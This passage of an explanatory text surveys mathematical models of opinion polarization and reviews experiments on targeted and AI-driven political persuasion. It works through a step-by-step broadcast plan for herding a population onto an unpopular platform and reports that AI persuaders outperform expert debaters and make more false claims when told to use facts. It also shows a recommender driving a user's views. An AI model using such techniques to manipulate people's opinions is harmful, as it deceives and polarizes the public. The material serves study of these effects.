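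### Rivals with a negative inner product

Opinions still polarize when the inner product of $v$ and $v'$ is negative. The messages $v'$ and $-v'$ have the same effect, so we can replace $v'$ with $-v'$ to make the inner product positive. One camp then lies between $v$ and $-v'$, and the other between $-v$ and $v'$.

The electric-car advertisement is (0.66, 0, 0, 0.75). The rival message, (0.66, 0, 0, -0.75), also supports climate policy but attacks the car. Their inner product is -0.125. After the replacement, both messages favour the car and differ only about the climate. The camps therefore form around the car, even though the two campaigns agree on climate policy.

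Dana, who wants stricter climate policy and has no view of the car, agrees equally with both campaigns at first. By symmetry, she is equally likely to end up for or against the car. Emil starts with the opposite view on climate and also has no view of the car, so he ends up in the opposite camp to Dana. These messages are close to orthogonal, so people sort into camps slowly. If Dana hears only the car maker at first, the rival's message would push her further towards the car, instead of away from it, only after four advertisements with $\eta = 1$.

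### Campaigns at right angles

Now suppose that every message concerns a single issue. A message about guns alone is (1, 0), so each one multiplies a person's entry for guns by $1+\eta$ and leaves the other entries alone until rescaling. If $N_i$ messages about issue $i$ have gone out, then the opinion is proportional to

$$\big((1+\eta)^{N_1}u_1,\;(1+\eta)^{N_2}u_2,\;\dots,\;(1+\eta)^{N_d}u_d\big)$$

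where $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are the original entries. This is the formula in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*. The order of the messages makes no difference, because only the counts appear in it. No entry changes sign either, so nobody ever switches sides on an issue.

Ana, at (0.8, 0.6), and Ben, at (0.6, -0.8), agree about guns and disagree about the climate. The inner product of their opinions starts at 0. With $\eta = 1$, it then depends only on which issue has had more messages.

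| Messages so far | Ana | Ben | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more on guns | (1.00, 0.09) | (0.99, -0.16) | 0.97 |
| One more on guns | (0.94, 0.35) | (0.83, -0.55) | 0.58 |
| Equal numbers | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, -0.80) | 0 |
| One more on climate | (0.55, 0.83) | (0.35, -0.94) | -0.58 |
| Three more on climate | (0.16, 0.99) | (0.09, -1.00) | -0.97 |

When guns dominate the news, Ana and Ben are near-allies. When the climate dominates, they are near-opposites. Neither has changed sides on anything.

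If a fair coin picks the issue each time, the difference between the number of times each issue has been picked is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. This walk returns to zero infinitely often, and each time it does, Ana's and Ben's opinions are at right angles again. Their opinions therefore never converge to being equal or opposite, so strong polarization does not occur.

But the lead also tends to grow, typically to about the square root of the number of messages. The chance that the two counts differ by no more than two is about 24 percent after 100 messages and 2.4 percent after 10,000. At any given time after many messages, Ana and Ben very probably either nearly agree or are nearly opposed. This is *weak polarization*, in which the probability that two opinions are nearly equal or nearly opposite approaches 1, but they need not stay that way. *Polarization in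 Geometric Opinion Dynamics* proves that this case has weak polarization but not strong polarization.

The difference affects who belongs to which camp. While gun control is the leading issue, everyone is near one of the two extremes on it, and the camps are those for and against stricter gun laws. When climate becomes the leading issue, the population divides over climate instead, and Ben becomes Ana's opponent. Issue alignment would remove this kind of cross-cutting conflict.

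The polarization score $\rho$ is misleading here because it can be high even when issues are not aligned. With equal numbers of people at the four corners of the square, $\rho$ is 0.75. If people then receive three more messages about guns than about the climate, $\rho$ rises to 0.99, almost the value for two opposed camps, because the gun entry now makes up nearly the whole length of every vector. But a person's side on guns still does not predict their side on the climate, since half of each gun camp supports stricter climate policy and half opposes it. Detecting alignment therefore requires the signs of people's opinions as well as the distances between them.

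### How often each campaign speaks

Weak polarization depends on each message being equally likely to be about either issue. Suppose instead that each message has a 60 percent chance of being about guns. After 100 messages, the expected lead of gun messages over climate messages is 20, and with $\eta = 1$ a lead of 20 multiplies the gun entry by about a million relative to the climate entry. With probability 1, the lead grows without limit, so everyone with any opinion on guns converges to one end or the other and stays there. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* notes that unequal frequencies restore strong polarization in this way.

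A small imbalance takes a long time to matter. If 51 percent of messages are about guns, their expected lead after 1,000 messages is also 20, but random fluctuations are typically about 32. After 10,000 messages the expected lead is 200, twice the typical fluctuation. In either case, people end up divided on a single issue. Everyone's climate opinions shrink towards zero, and both camps include people who initially supported stricter climate policy.

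Strict alternation between orthogonal messages produces no camps at all. Hązła and colleagues simulated 500 people and two advertisers who took turns, one tying a product to the first of three existing issues and the other tying a second product to the second issue. The messages were

$$v_1 = (0.66,\,0,\,0,\,0.75,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (0,\,0.66,\,0,\,0,\,0.75)$$

After six messages from each advertiser, opinions on the two products had spread towards the extremes, but opinions on the first two issues were scattered around a circle.

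The formula for single-issue messages explains this pattern, since it works for any orthogonal messages if we measure opinions along the messages instead of the issues. Each round multiplies a person's agreement with $v_1$ and with $v_2$ by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose the products are an electric car, tied to climate policy, and a gun safe, tied to stricter gun laws. Dana starts at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), with climate first and guns second, and ends at about (0.40, 0.53, 0, 0.45, 0.60). Emil starts at (-0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) and ends at about (-0.40, 0.53, 0, -0.45, 0.60). They disagree about the car, as they did about the climate, and both like the gun safe. The inner product of their opinions is 0.28 at the start and after every complete round. Five advertisements from the car maker alone had lowered it to -0.99.

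### Messages in random directions

Random messages are the opposite extreme from a planned campaign. Hązła and colleagues modelled them by drawing each message independently and uniformly from all directions and broadcasting it to everyone. They proved that this also causes strong polarization with any step size and any starting opinions, for two or more issues. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* describes the result as covering only two issues, which is out of date.

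The proof follows the angle between two people's opinions, starting with the case of two issues. Every message on one side of a person's opinion has an equally likely mirror image on the other side, which moves the opinion just as far in the opposite direction. Each person's average movement is therefore zero, and so is the average change in the angle from one person's opinion to the other's.

The area calculation shows that two people can't overtake each other. A message multiplies the signed area spanned by their opinions by a positive number, so whoever is ahead in the anticlockwise direction stays ahead. If overtaking were possible, this argument could fail, because an angle of minus 10 degrees counts as 10 when we measure how far apart two people are. With more than two issues, only the part of a message in the plane of the two opinions affects their relation, and it works like a two-issue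 message with a smaller step size.

The angle is therefore a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{t+1}\mid\alpha_t]=\alpha_t$$

A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example of a martingale. A martingale that can't leave a fixed range must converge, and the angle can't go below 0 or above 180 degrees. It can only converge to 0 or 180 degrees, because at any angle in between, there is a set of messages that would change it by a definite amount, and messages from that set keep arriving.

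The same fact gives the odds. The average of the final angle over all possible message sequences must equal the starting angle. If the final angle is 180 degrees with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the average is $180p$, so

$$p=\frac{\alpha_0}{180^\circ}$$

Two people who start 60 degrees apart have a one in three chance of ending up completely opposed. For Ana and Ben, who start 90 degrees apart, the chance is one half. Ben and Carla take the same side on both issues and start only 16 degrees apart, but their chance is still 9 percent. Neither the step size nor the number of issues affects these probabilities.

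The odds would be the same if the sender picked one message at random and repeated it forever, because the chance that a random message finds two people on opposite sides is also the angle between their opinions, in degrees, divided by 180. But the two end points are fixed when a single message is repeated, whereas with fresh random messages the camps keep their members while their positions keep changing. Supporters of stricter gun laws may also support stricter climate policy for a while, and later they may oppose it.

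The camps are usually about equal in size if the starting opinions come from a distribution that gives a view and its opposite the same weight. People who start at $u$ and $-u$ always end up in opposite camps. If a coin toss decides whether each person's starting opinion is replaced with its opposite, the distribution of opinions stays the same, but each person is assigned to a camp at random. With 500 people, each camp would typically have 250 members, give or take about 11. Hązła and colleagues add that convergence is fast in theory and simulation.

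### What bundling issues does

Although the theorems cover only the angles between messages, they suggest that campaign messages combining several issues create issue alignment, while single-issue messages leave each person on the same side of every issue. Single-issue messages can make people care about guns one month and the climate the next, and they can produce a lasting split over one of the two. But they cannot turn a supporter of stricter climate policy into an opponent, because the climate entry in that person's opinion vector never crosses zero.

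A small share of bundled messages is enough to change this. Suppose nearly all messages are about guns alone or the climate alone, and one in a hundred supports stricter rules on both. People who support both agree with all three messages, so they never change sides on either issue, and the same holds for people who oppose both. For people with mixed views, with $\eta = 1$, the bundled message changes the weaker stance to match the stronger one whenever the stronger entry is more than three times the size of the weaker. Single-issue messages regularly create such imbalances, so everyone with mixed views eventually joins one of the two consistent groups and never leaves it. A person's side on guns then predicts their side on the climate perfectly. If bundled messages are rarer, this only takes longer.

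People can still switch sides on an issue when messages are orthogonal, because each message can combine positions on several issues. Suppose one campaign supports stricter rules on both issues, (0.71, 0.71), and another supports stricter gun laws and looser climate policy, (0.71, -0.71). Their inner product is zero, so nobody changes sides on either message as a whole. But if the second campaign sends four more messages than the first, Ana moves from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.93, -0.36). She now opposes stricter climate policy, even though she has agreed overall with the first campaign throughout.

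A model built on different assumptions shows a similar contrast between separate and overlapping topics. In *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 people who influence one another on two topics and mostly contact others with similar opinions. Two topics overlap when some arguments bear on both, as with the rights of same-sex couples and of transgender people. Each person's opinions fade unless contacts reinforce them. When controversial topics do not overlap, people split on both, but a person's side on one is unrelated to their side on the other, whereas when the topics overlap, people who share a side on one tend to share a side on the other.

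The model by Baumann and colleagues doesn't fix the length of opinions or include recoil. When two people take opposite sides on a topic, contact weakens the convictions of both. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on those two features of the geometric model. Both models assume that a message or conversation about one issue can change opinions on another. In Baumann and colleagues' model, this happens because the topics themselves overlap, whereas in the geometric model a sender can link two unrelated issues by putting them in the same advertisement.

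The models also differ in what they predict for small overlaps. According to Starnini and colleagues, opinions in the simulated population align only once the overlap passes a critical threshold. The geometric model seems to have no such threshold, since Furstenberg's theorem applies at any nonzero inner product. Baumann and colleagues found that opinions on more controversial topics are more likely to be correlated, even if the topics have little in common. When they compared the model with American election surveys, they found pairs of topics on which opinions were polarized and aligned in ways that the similarity of the topics could not easily explain. Bundling by senders could explain those pairs, but so could other causes, such as party loyalty.

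### Other ways of reacting

In the variant where people react only to whether they agree, which *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* calls the signed model, the first step of the update is

$$w = u + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\langle u,v\rangle)\,v$$

The paper proves strong polarization under this rule for a range of random message distributions that includes more than the uniform one. A short calculation shows why the rule tends to polarize opinions. If two people are on the same side of a message, both add the same vector to their opinions, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. Their opinions now have length at least $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so rescaling divides that distance by at least that number, which is about 1.41 for $\eta = 1$. If they are on opposite sides, the distance between one person's opinion and the opposite of the other's shrinks in the same way.

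Allies therefore draw closer with almost every message, but a rare one can push them far apart. Two people 2 degrees apart are on opposite sides of one random message in 90. With $\eta = 1$, that message leaves them about 90 degrees apart. This risk shrinks as they get closer, fast enough that they eventually stop separating.

With orthogonal messages under the signed rule, the hundredth message moves people as much as the first. Even after many messages about guns have brought Ana and Ben close to (1, 0), a single message about the climate puts them nearly at right angles to each other. The chance of finding them that far apart does not shrink with time, so this case lacks even weak polarization.

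Unequal attraction and repulsion also undo weak polarization. Suppose the step size is 0.9 when people agree with a message and 0.1 when they disagree, and messages for stricter gun laws and for stricter climate policy are equally common. Each gun message multiplies Ben's support for stricter gun laws by 1.9, while each climate message multiplies his opposition to stricter climate policy by only 1.1. In the long run, he cares only about guns. Someone who opposes stricter gun laws and supports stricter climate policy ends up caring only about the climate, so their opinions end up permanently at right angles.

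Polarization by aligned messages is more robust. People still end up in one of the two opposite cones, because the argument that everyone enters a cone and nobody leaves does not depend on equal step sizes. The two camps' opinions are no longer exact opposites, since one camp moves faster than the other.

When people influence each other and there are no broadcasts, every opinion also acts as a message. In 2024, Alidou and colleagues studied populations divided into nearly orthogonal groups, which could represent communities interested in different topics. They simulated 100 people with opinions on four issues, using a step size of 0.1. Initially, every pair's inner product was within 0.001 of zero or of its value at full agreement or opposition. The groups still merged into two opposed camps. They also proved that under the signed rule this happens from any starting point, even exact right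 angles, because a perfectly neutral person still moves.

The ordinary rule was harder to analyse, because in a nearly orthogonal population each conversation barely changes opinions. With two issues, some sequence of conversations within a fixed maximum length can always get the population out of this state, but with three or more issues there is no such maximum. Alidou and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by tracking the logarithm of the largest inner product between groups, which behaves much like a random walk that drifts in one direction. They proved that the groups eventually merge, but did not estimate how long that takes. The proof also requires that anyone can influence anyone else, so it does not cover people who talk only to their contacts in a social network.

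## Persuaders who choose their message to win support

The senders discussed so far used fixed or random messages. A persuader who knows what people think can instead plan a campaign that uses different messages at different stages. Hązła and colleagues ask how many people such a persuader could win over, first with unlimited messages and then with only one.

### How many people one campaign can bring together

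Suppose a party wants as many people as possible to converge to its platform, the target $v^*$, and can broadcast as many messages as it likes. An *open hemisphere* is half the sphere without its edge (half the circle when there are two issues), or formally the set of all opinions that have a positive inner product with some vector $a$. Hązła and colleagues proved that the party can bring $k$ people to the target if and only if some open hemisphere contains at least $k$ of the starting opinions. This condition does not depend on the target, so the party can win as many people for an unpopular platform as for a popular one, although the unpopular platform takes more messages.

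The party reaches this limit in two stages. First it repeats the message $a$ at the centre of the fullest hemisphere. Everyone in that hemisphere agrees with $a$ on balance, so by the tangent law they gather as closely around it as the party likes. People in a tight bunch react to later messages in almost the same way, and the party can now move them around the sphere together. If the target has a positive inner product with $a$, the party simply repeats the target. If not, it first repeats a message halfway between the two. (A target exactly opposite $a$ has no halfway point, so the party needs two stops on the way.)

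Ana (0.8, 0.6), Ben (0.6, -0.8) and Carla (0.8, -0.6) all support stricter gun laws. Suppose a party's platform is (-0.6, 0.8), which combines looser gun laws with stricter climate policy. Ben is exactly opposite the platform, Carla is nearly opposite, and Ana is neutral, so broadcasting it would win none of them. Instead, the party first sends five messages that only support stricter gun laws. With $\eta = 1$, these leave all three within 3 degrees of (1, 0). The party then sends five messages at (0.45, 0.89), halfway between (1, 0) and the platform, and five at the platform itself. These bring all three within 5 degrees of the platform, so they now oppose stricter gun laws.

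No strategy can exceed the hemisphere limit, for two reasons. First, no broadcast can unite two people who start at exactly opposite points, because every message moves them to points that are again opposite. Ben's starting point opposite the target was no obstacle because nobody else started at the target. Second, the update is linear before rescaling, so an opinion that is a sum of positive multiples of other opinions remains such a sum after every message, though the multiples change. If those other opinions all converge to the target, this one must too.

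If a group fits in no open hemisphere, a standard theorem about separating planes implies that some weighted average of its members' opinions is zero. Rearranging that equation gives the exact opposite of one member's opinion as a sum of positive multiples of the others' opinions. If all the others reached the target, an imaginary person at that opposite point would reach it too, and the real member would end up on the far side of the sphere from the target.

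With two issues, three people whose opinions are spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to show this. No two of them are opposite, so any two fit in an open half circle, but all three do not. The point opposite the third person lies midway between the first two, so whichever way the party moves those two, the third moves in the opposite direction.

In general, the people in the opposite hemisphere converge to $-v^*$, so the best strategy polarizes the population. If opinions are spread evenly over the sphere and there are many more people than issues, every hemisphere contains about half the people, and Hązła and colleagues note that repeating a random message does nearly as well as the best strategy. Choosing the message carefully wins more people than a random message would when opinions are lopsided or there are many issues. If there are at least as many issues as people, and nobody's opinion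 is a linear combination of other people's, everyone fits in one hemisphere.

Hązła and colleagues compare this to political campaigns that build a consensus around a compromise and then nudge it in another direction. They suggest that the Republican and Democratic parties' swap of positions on certain issues in the 20th century might be an extreme case, though they do not test this. The hemisphere limit applies only to broadcasts. A recommender that chose messages separately for each person could lead even people with exactly opposite opinions to the same target opinion.

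### Why the best plan is hard to find

To carry out the plan, the party has to find the hemisphere containing the most people. It can easily get half the population, because for any direction, either that direction or its opposite has a positive inner product with at least half the people, leaving aside anyone exactly on the edge. Hązła and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, no efficient algorithm always finds a hemisphere with more than a share $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the people, even when limited to populations in which some hemisphere contains more than $1-\varepsilon$. So a party might be able to win 99 percent of the population with the right campaign and still have no efficient method that guarantees it 51 percent.

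An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The hardness comes from a problem in machine learning. Suppose a program represents each email as a list of numbers and has to separate spam from ordinary mail with a flat boundary, but some of the labels it learns from are wrong. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that finding a boundary that gets much more than half the labels right is hard, even if some boundary gets nearly all of them right. To turn emails into opinions, add an entry of 1 to each list, which lets every boundary pass through the origin. Then replace each spam email by its opposite and rescale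 everything to length 1. A boundary that had separated spam from ordinary mail now has all the emails on one side, and that side is a full hemisphere. An efficient way to find full hemispheres would therefore solve the spam problem too. (Hązła and colleagues reverse the spam before adding the extra entry, which gives the standard problem only for boundaries that already pass through the origin.)

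If one hemisphere contains everyone, linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds it quickly. The problem is difficult when one percent of people do not fit, because the party also has to work out which people to leave out.

The theorem matters less when there are few issues. With $n$ people and $d$ issues, the party can find the best hemisphere by checking on the order of $n^d$ candidates. For 500 people, that is about 125 million candidates with three issues, which a computer can manage, but about $10^{27}$ with ten. The problem also becomes easier if the best hemisphere stays nearly as full when its edge shifts slightly. For any fixed margin $\mu$, an algorithm by Ben-David and Simon efficiently finds a hemisphere with at least as many people as any message could attract with an inner product above $\mu$. Its running time can rise steeply as $\mu$ shrinks, so the problem stays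 hard when many people only barely agree with the gathering message.

These are also worst-case results. Any given efficient algorithm fails on some populations, but real populations may be much easier cases. A greater obstacle in practice is that the party needs to know everyone's opinions, which Hązła and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

### One advertisement and two customers

Most advertisers cannot afford an endless campaign. Hązła and colleagues therefore also consider an advertiser who can send one message, with $\eta = 1$, about a product on which nobody has an opinion yet. A person buys if their entry for the product rises above a threshold $T$. Someone whose inner product with the message is $k$ ends up with the product entry

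$$\frac{k\,m}{\sqrt{1+3k^2}}$$

where $m$ is the message's own entry for the product. The advertiser faces a trade-off. A message that is mostly about the product gives people little to agree with, while a message that is mostly about their existing opinions wins their agreement but says little about the product.

Suppose there are two potential customers whose opinions have inner product $c$. To court only the first, the advertiser combines that person's own opinion with the product. If a share $q$ of the message's squared length goes to the existing opinion, the product entry becomes

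$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{1+3q}}$$

This is largest at $q = 1/3$, where it equals exactly 1/3. The second person's inner product with this message is $c/\sqrt3$. Before rescaling, the inner product of the two customers is $2c$, and their vectors have lengths $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, so it ends up at

$$c_{\text{one}}=\frac{\sqrt2\,c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

$c$ keeps its sign and grows in size. Courting one person therefore brings people who already agree closer together and moves people who disagree further apart.

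To court both, the advertiser builds the message around the direction midway between their opinions, so both have the same inner product $k$ with it. Their new inner product is then

$$1-\frac{1-c}{1+3k^2}$$

which is always higher than before. When the advertiser chooses the balance between existing issues and the product that raises both product entries the most, $1+3k^2$ equals $\sqrt{(5+3c)/2}$, and the result is

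$$c_{\text{two}}=1-\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-c)}{\sqrt{3c+5}}$$

Hązła and colleagues call the difference $c_{\text{two}}-c_{\text{one}}$ the *polarization cost*. It is never negative.

Suppose the product is an electric car. Gita strongly supports stricter climate policy, Hugo strongly opposes it, and both mildly support stricter gun laws. The inner product of their opinions is -0.5. The entries below are for climate policy, gun laws and the car.

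| | Gita | Hugo | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement | (0.87, 0.50, 0) | (-0.87, 0.50, 0) | -0.50 |
| After courting both | (0.75, 0.62, 0.22) | (-0.75, 0.62, 0.22) | -0.13 |
| After courting Gita | (0.82, 0.47, 0.33) | (-0.90, 0.37, -0.21) | -0.63 |

The advertisement aimed at both Gita and Hugo links the car to gun laws, the one subject on which they agree, and leaves out the climate. The advertisement aimed at Gita alone appeals to her whole outlook, most of which Hugo rejects. The polarization cost is about 0.50.

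Which advertisement sells the most cars depends on how much enthusiasm a purchase requires. If the threshold is below 0.22, appealing to both people sells two cars. Between 0.22 and 0.33, appealing to both sells none, while appealing to Gita sells one. Above 0.33, a single message cannot sell any. An advertiser therefore has a reason to divide people only when a purchase or decision needs a strong commitment.

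| Starting inner product | After courting both | After courting one | Polarization cost | Thresholds at which courting one pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.9 | -0.77 | -0.95 | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| -0.5 | -0.13 | -0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

Hązła and colleagues conclude that a society that is already somewhat divided is especially vulnerable. Around -0.5, the loss is close to its maximum, the range of thresholds is fairly wide, and trying to win one person's support makes existing disagreement worse.

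The polarization harms people other than the advertiser, who earns the same from Gita's purchase whether or not she and Hugo still get on. Economists call such a side effect an externality, like smoke from a factory. But the polarization cost compares the outcome with what the unifying advertisement would have produced, not with what would have happened without any advertisement. Of the 0.50 in the example, only 0.13 is new disagreement, and the other 0.37 is agreement that the unifying advertisement would have created. When the customers start out neutral or friendly towards each other, the whole polarization cost is this missed agreement.

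The dilemma also depends on the advertiser having only one message. If the advertisement about gun laws ran twice, Gita's and Hugo's car entries would both reach 0.46, enough to sell each of them a car at any threshold in the disputed range. The dilemma could return for a purchase with a higher threshold.

With many customers, the best single advertisement wins over everyone whose agreement with its non-product part exceeds $2T/(1-3T^2)$. These people fill a cap of the sphere, so the advertiser looks for the cap of that size that contains the most people. As $T$ approaches zero, the cap grows into a hemisphere. If opinions are spread evenly over three issues, about 40 percent of people buy the product at a threshold of 0.1 and about 9 percent at 0.3. In both cases, half the population comes to dislike the product, which the advertiser has no reason to avoid.

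### A ruler who prefers an evenly divided public

These advertisers cause division as a by-product, whereas *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) describes an elite that has a reason to want it. The model covers a single yes-or-no issue and represents public opinion as one number, the share $p$ of people who support policy 1. Opinion is more polarized the closer $p$ is to one half. The model therefore cannot show whether opinions on different issues line up, or how extreme anyone's views are.

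In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies, chosen at random. It gains a benefit $H$ if it carries out that policy, which requires majority support. Before the decision, it can shift $p$ at a cost that rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift. Opinion then stays where the elite left it until the next period, when the elite may prefer the other policy.

Suppose 60 percent of people support the policy that the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite tomorrow. If the elite does nothing now, it may have to shift opinion by 10 percentage points at once tomorrow. When costs rise with the square of the shift, tomorrow matters as much as today, and $H$ is large enough to justify the effort, the elite does best to lower support to about 57 percent now and do the rest later if necessary. This reduces its expected cost by a third. Kunievsky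 proves that, whatever the starting point and however long the horizon, a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and that opinion stays evenly split once it gets there.

An elite takes larger steps when persuasion costs less. In Kunievsky's numerical examples, an elite with high costs leaves most distributions of opinion unchanged, while one with low costs intervenes across a much wider range. AI could lower these costs by writing, testing and adapting messages at scale. But if AI also made the future easier to predict, that could make the steps smaller, because an elite that is confident it will want the same policy tomorrow has less need to prepare for a change.

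The argument is purely theoretical, and it seems odd that the elite in the example pays to weaken support for the policy it is carrying out. A government might do that by sustaining both sides of a debate, but Kunievsky offers no evidence that any government has done so for this reason.

In the second version, two elites always want opposite policies and take turns in power. Each chooses its move with the other's response in mind, unlike the rival campaigns with fixed messages. An evenly divided public is now a risk, because the rival can easily win it back. The elite in power may instead build a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than $H$. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions.

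For example, if $H = 1$ and shifting a share $x$ of the public costs $25x^2$, the rival gains nothing by shifting more than 20 percentage points, so a majority of 70 percent is safe. If the cost falls to a quarter of that, a safe majority has to be 90 percent. Cheaper persuasion can thus lead a ruling elite to seek more agreement, if it can afford the larger majority. Once the cost falls below $4x^2$, not even unanimity is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, low costs bring the public back to an even split, because neither elite can deter the other.

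### How much power targeting and AI add

Persuasive power is an input to both models, set by the step size in one and the cost of shifting opinion in the other. Experiments have measured how much targeting and AI add to it.

MIT News' *Study* describes how Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeted political advertisements in 2022. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about a US citizenship bill or a universal basic income and recorded which advertisements persuaded which people. Then they showed over 5,000 others a random advertisement, the most persuasive one overall, or one that a machine-learning model had picked to suit them. Targeting on a single trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the most persuasive advertisement. Using up to four traits added no benefit. The benefit of targeting differed greatly between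 the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

Early tests of whether tailoring makes AI-written messages more persuasive had mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to a reader's politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent benefit from matching advertisements to personality, equivalent to about 2,490 extra people persuaded per 100,000. That figure comes from a simulation based on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, and such ratings are weaker evidence than a change of opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither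 tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, separated these factors in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Giving the model information about the person, or training it on such information, added only 0.43 points on average to the change in rating, and never more than 1 point.

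Other changes had larger effects. The effect was 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 points when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

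*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But if the results of the large study hold generally, conversational AI would keep most of its persuasive power under laws that restrict personal targeting.

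Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes in 2024 with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. But Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that Trump voters made the larger shift, of 3.9 points. In Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. A chatbot that supported a person's existing choice had little effect, and few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote.

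*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a conversation about a neutral topic, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it no longer outperformed the debaters, who had by then received coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply. Among people who had opposed the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it, whereas in the geometric model a direct message only moves such people further away.

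When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is a problem for both models. In the geometric model, opinions don't drift back between messages, and Kunievsky's elite relies on shifts in support lasting. If most of a shift disappears within a year, keeping a public evenly divided requires constant spending and people's attention. Participants chatted for a median of 14 minutes in a paid study, and campaigns may struggle to get that much time from voters.

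Changing people's opinions does not necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Emphasizing facts about the issue worked very well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

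Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This weakens the assumption that people act once their opinion passes a threshold, but it supports the idea that a persuader may do best by courting one side. A campaign that wants signatures has a reason to focus on people who already agree with it, as the car advertiser does with Gita, even if its arguments would change more minds among everyone else.

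## Personalized recommendations and influence between users

A broadcaster sends everyone the same message, which attracts some people and repels others. A recommender, the software that fills a feed or queues the next video, can instead send each user something they already like. Dean and Morgenstern kept the broadcast model's update rule and changed only who gets which message. At each step, the recommender picks an item $v_t$ from a fixed catalogue for a user with opinion $u_t$. The inner product of $u_t$ and $v_t$ measures how much the user likes the item.

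Commercial recommenders predict how much a user will like an item in much the same way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes systems that represent each user and item as a vector, typically with 20 to 100 entries, and predict ratings from the inner product of the two. The software infers the entries from past behaviour, so they need not correspond to political issues. Such systems usually treat a user's vector as fixed, whereas Dean and Morgenstern allow it to change.

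### Why liking is easy to maximize

Dean and Morgenstern judge a recommender by its *regret*, the total amount by which it falls short of a perfect score. If $r_t$ is the score at step $t$ and the highest possible score is 1, the regret after $T$ items is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-r_t)$$

The platform's score depends on its goal. If it wants users to like what they see, the score is $\langle u_t,v_t\rangle$, which measures how much the user likes the current item. If it wants to leave users' opinions alone, the score is $\langle u_t,u_0\rangle$, which measures how closely the user's current opinion matches their original one.

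The recommender can easily maximize liking by choosing any item that the user leans towards, however slightly, and repeating it. Ben, at (0.6, -0.8), supports stricter gun laws but opposes stricter climate policy more strongly. He would rate the item (-0.6, -0.8), which opposes both, at only 0.28. With $\eta = 1$, his next ratings of the same item are 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. The total regret never exceeds 1.6, so his average rating over 1,000 recommendations is above 0.998, and by then he opposes stricter gun laws.

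The proof uses the tangent law. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the opinion and the item, the shortfall $1-\cos\theta_t$ is at most $\tan^2\theta_t$, and each showing divides $\tan^2\theta_t$ by $(1+\eta)^2$. Adding up this shrinking series gives

$$R(T)\le\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{\eta^2+2\eta}\,\tan^2\theta_0$$

which does not depend on $T$. (The printed proposition has $\eta^2+1$ in the numerator, but the proof gives $(1+\eta)^2$.) A better first choice lowers the regret, but only by a fixed amount. For an item that Ben initially rated 0.96, the total would be about 0.05.

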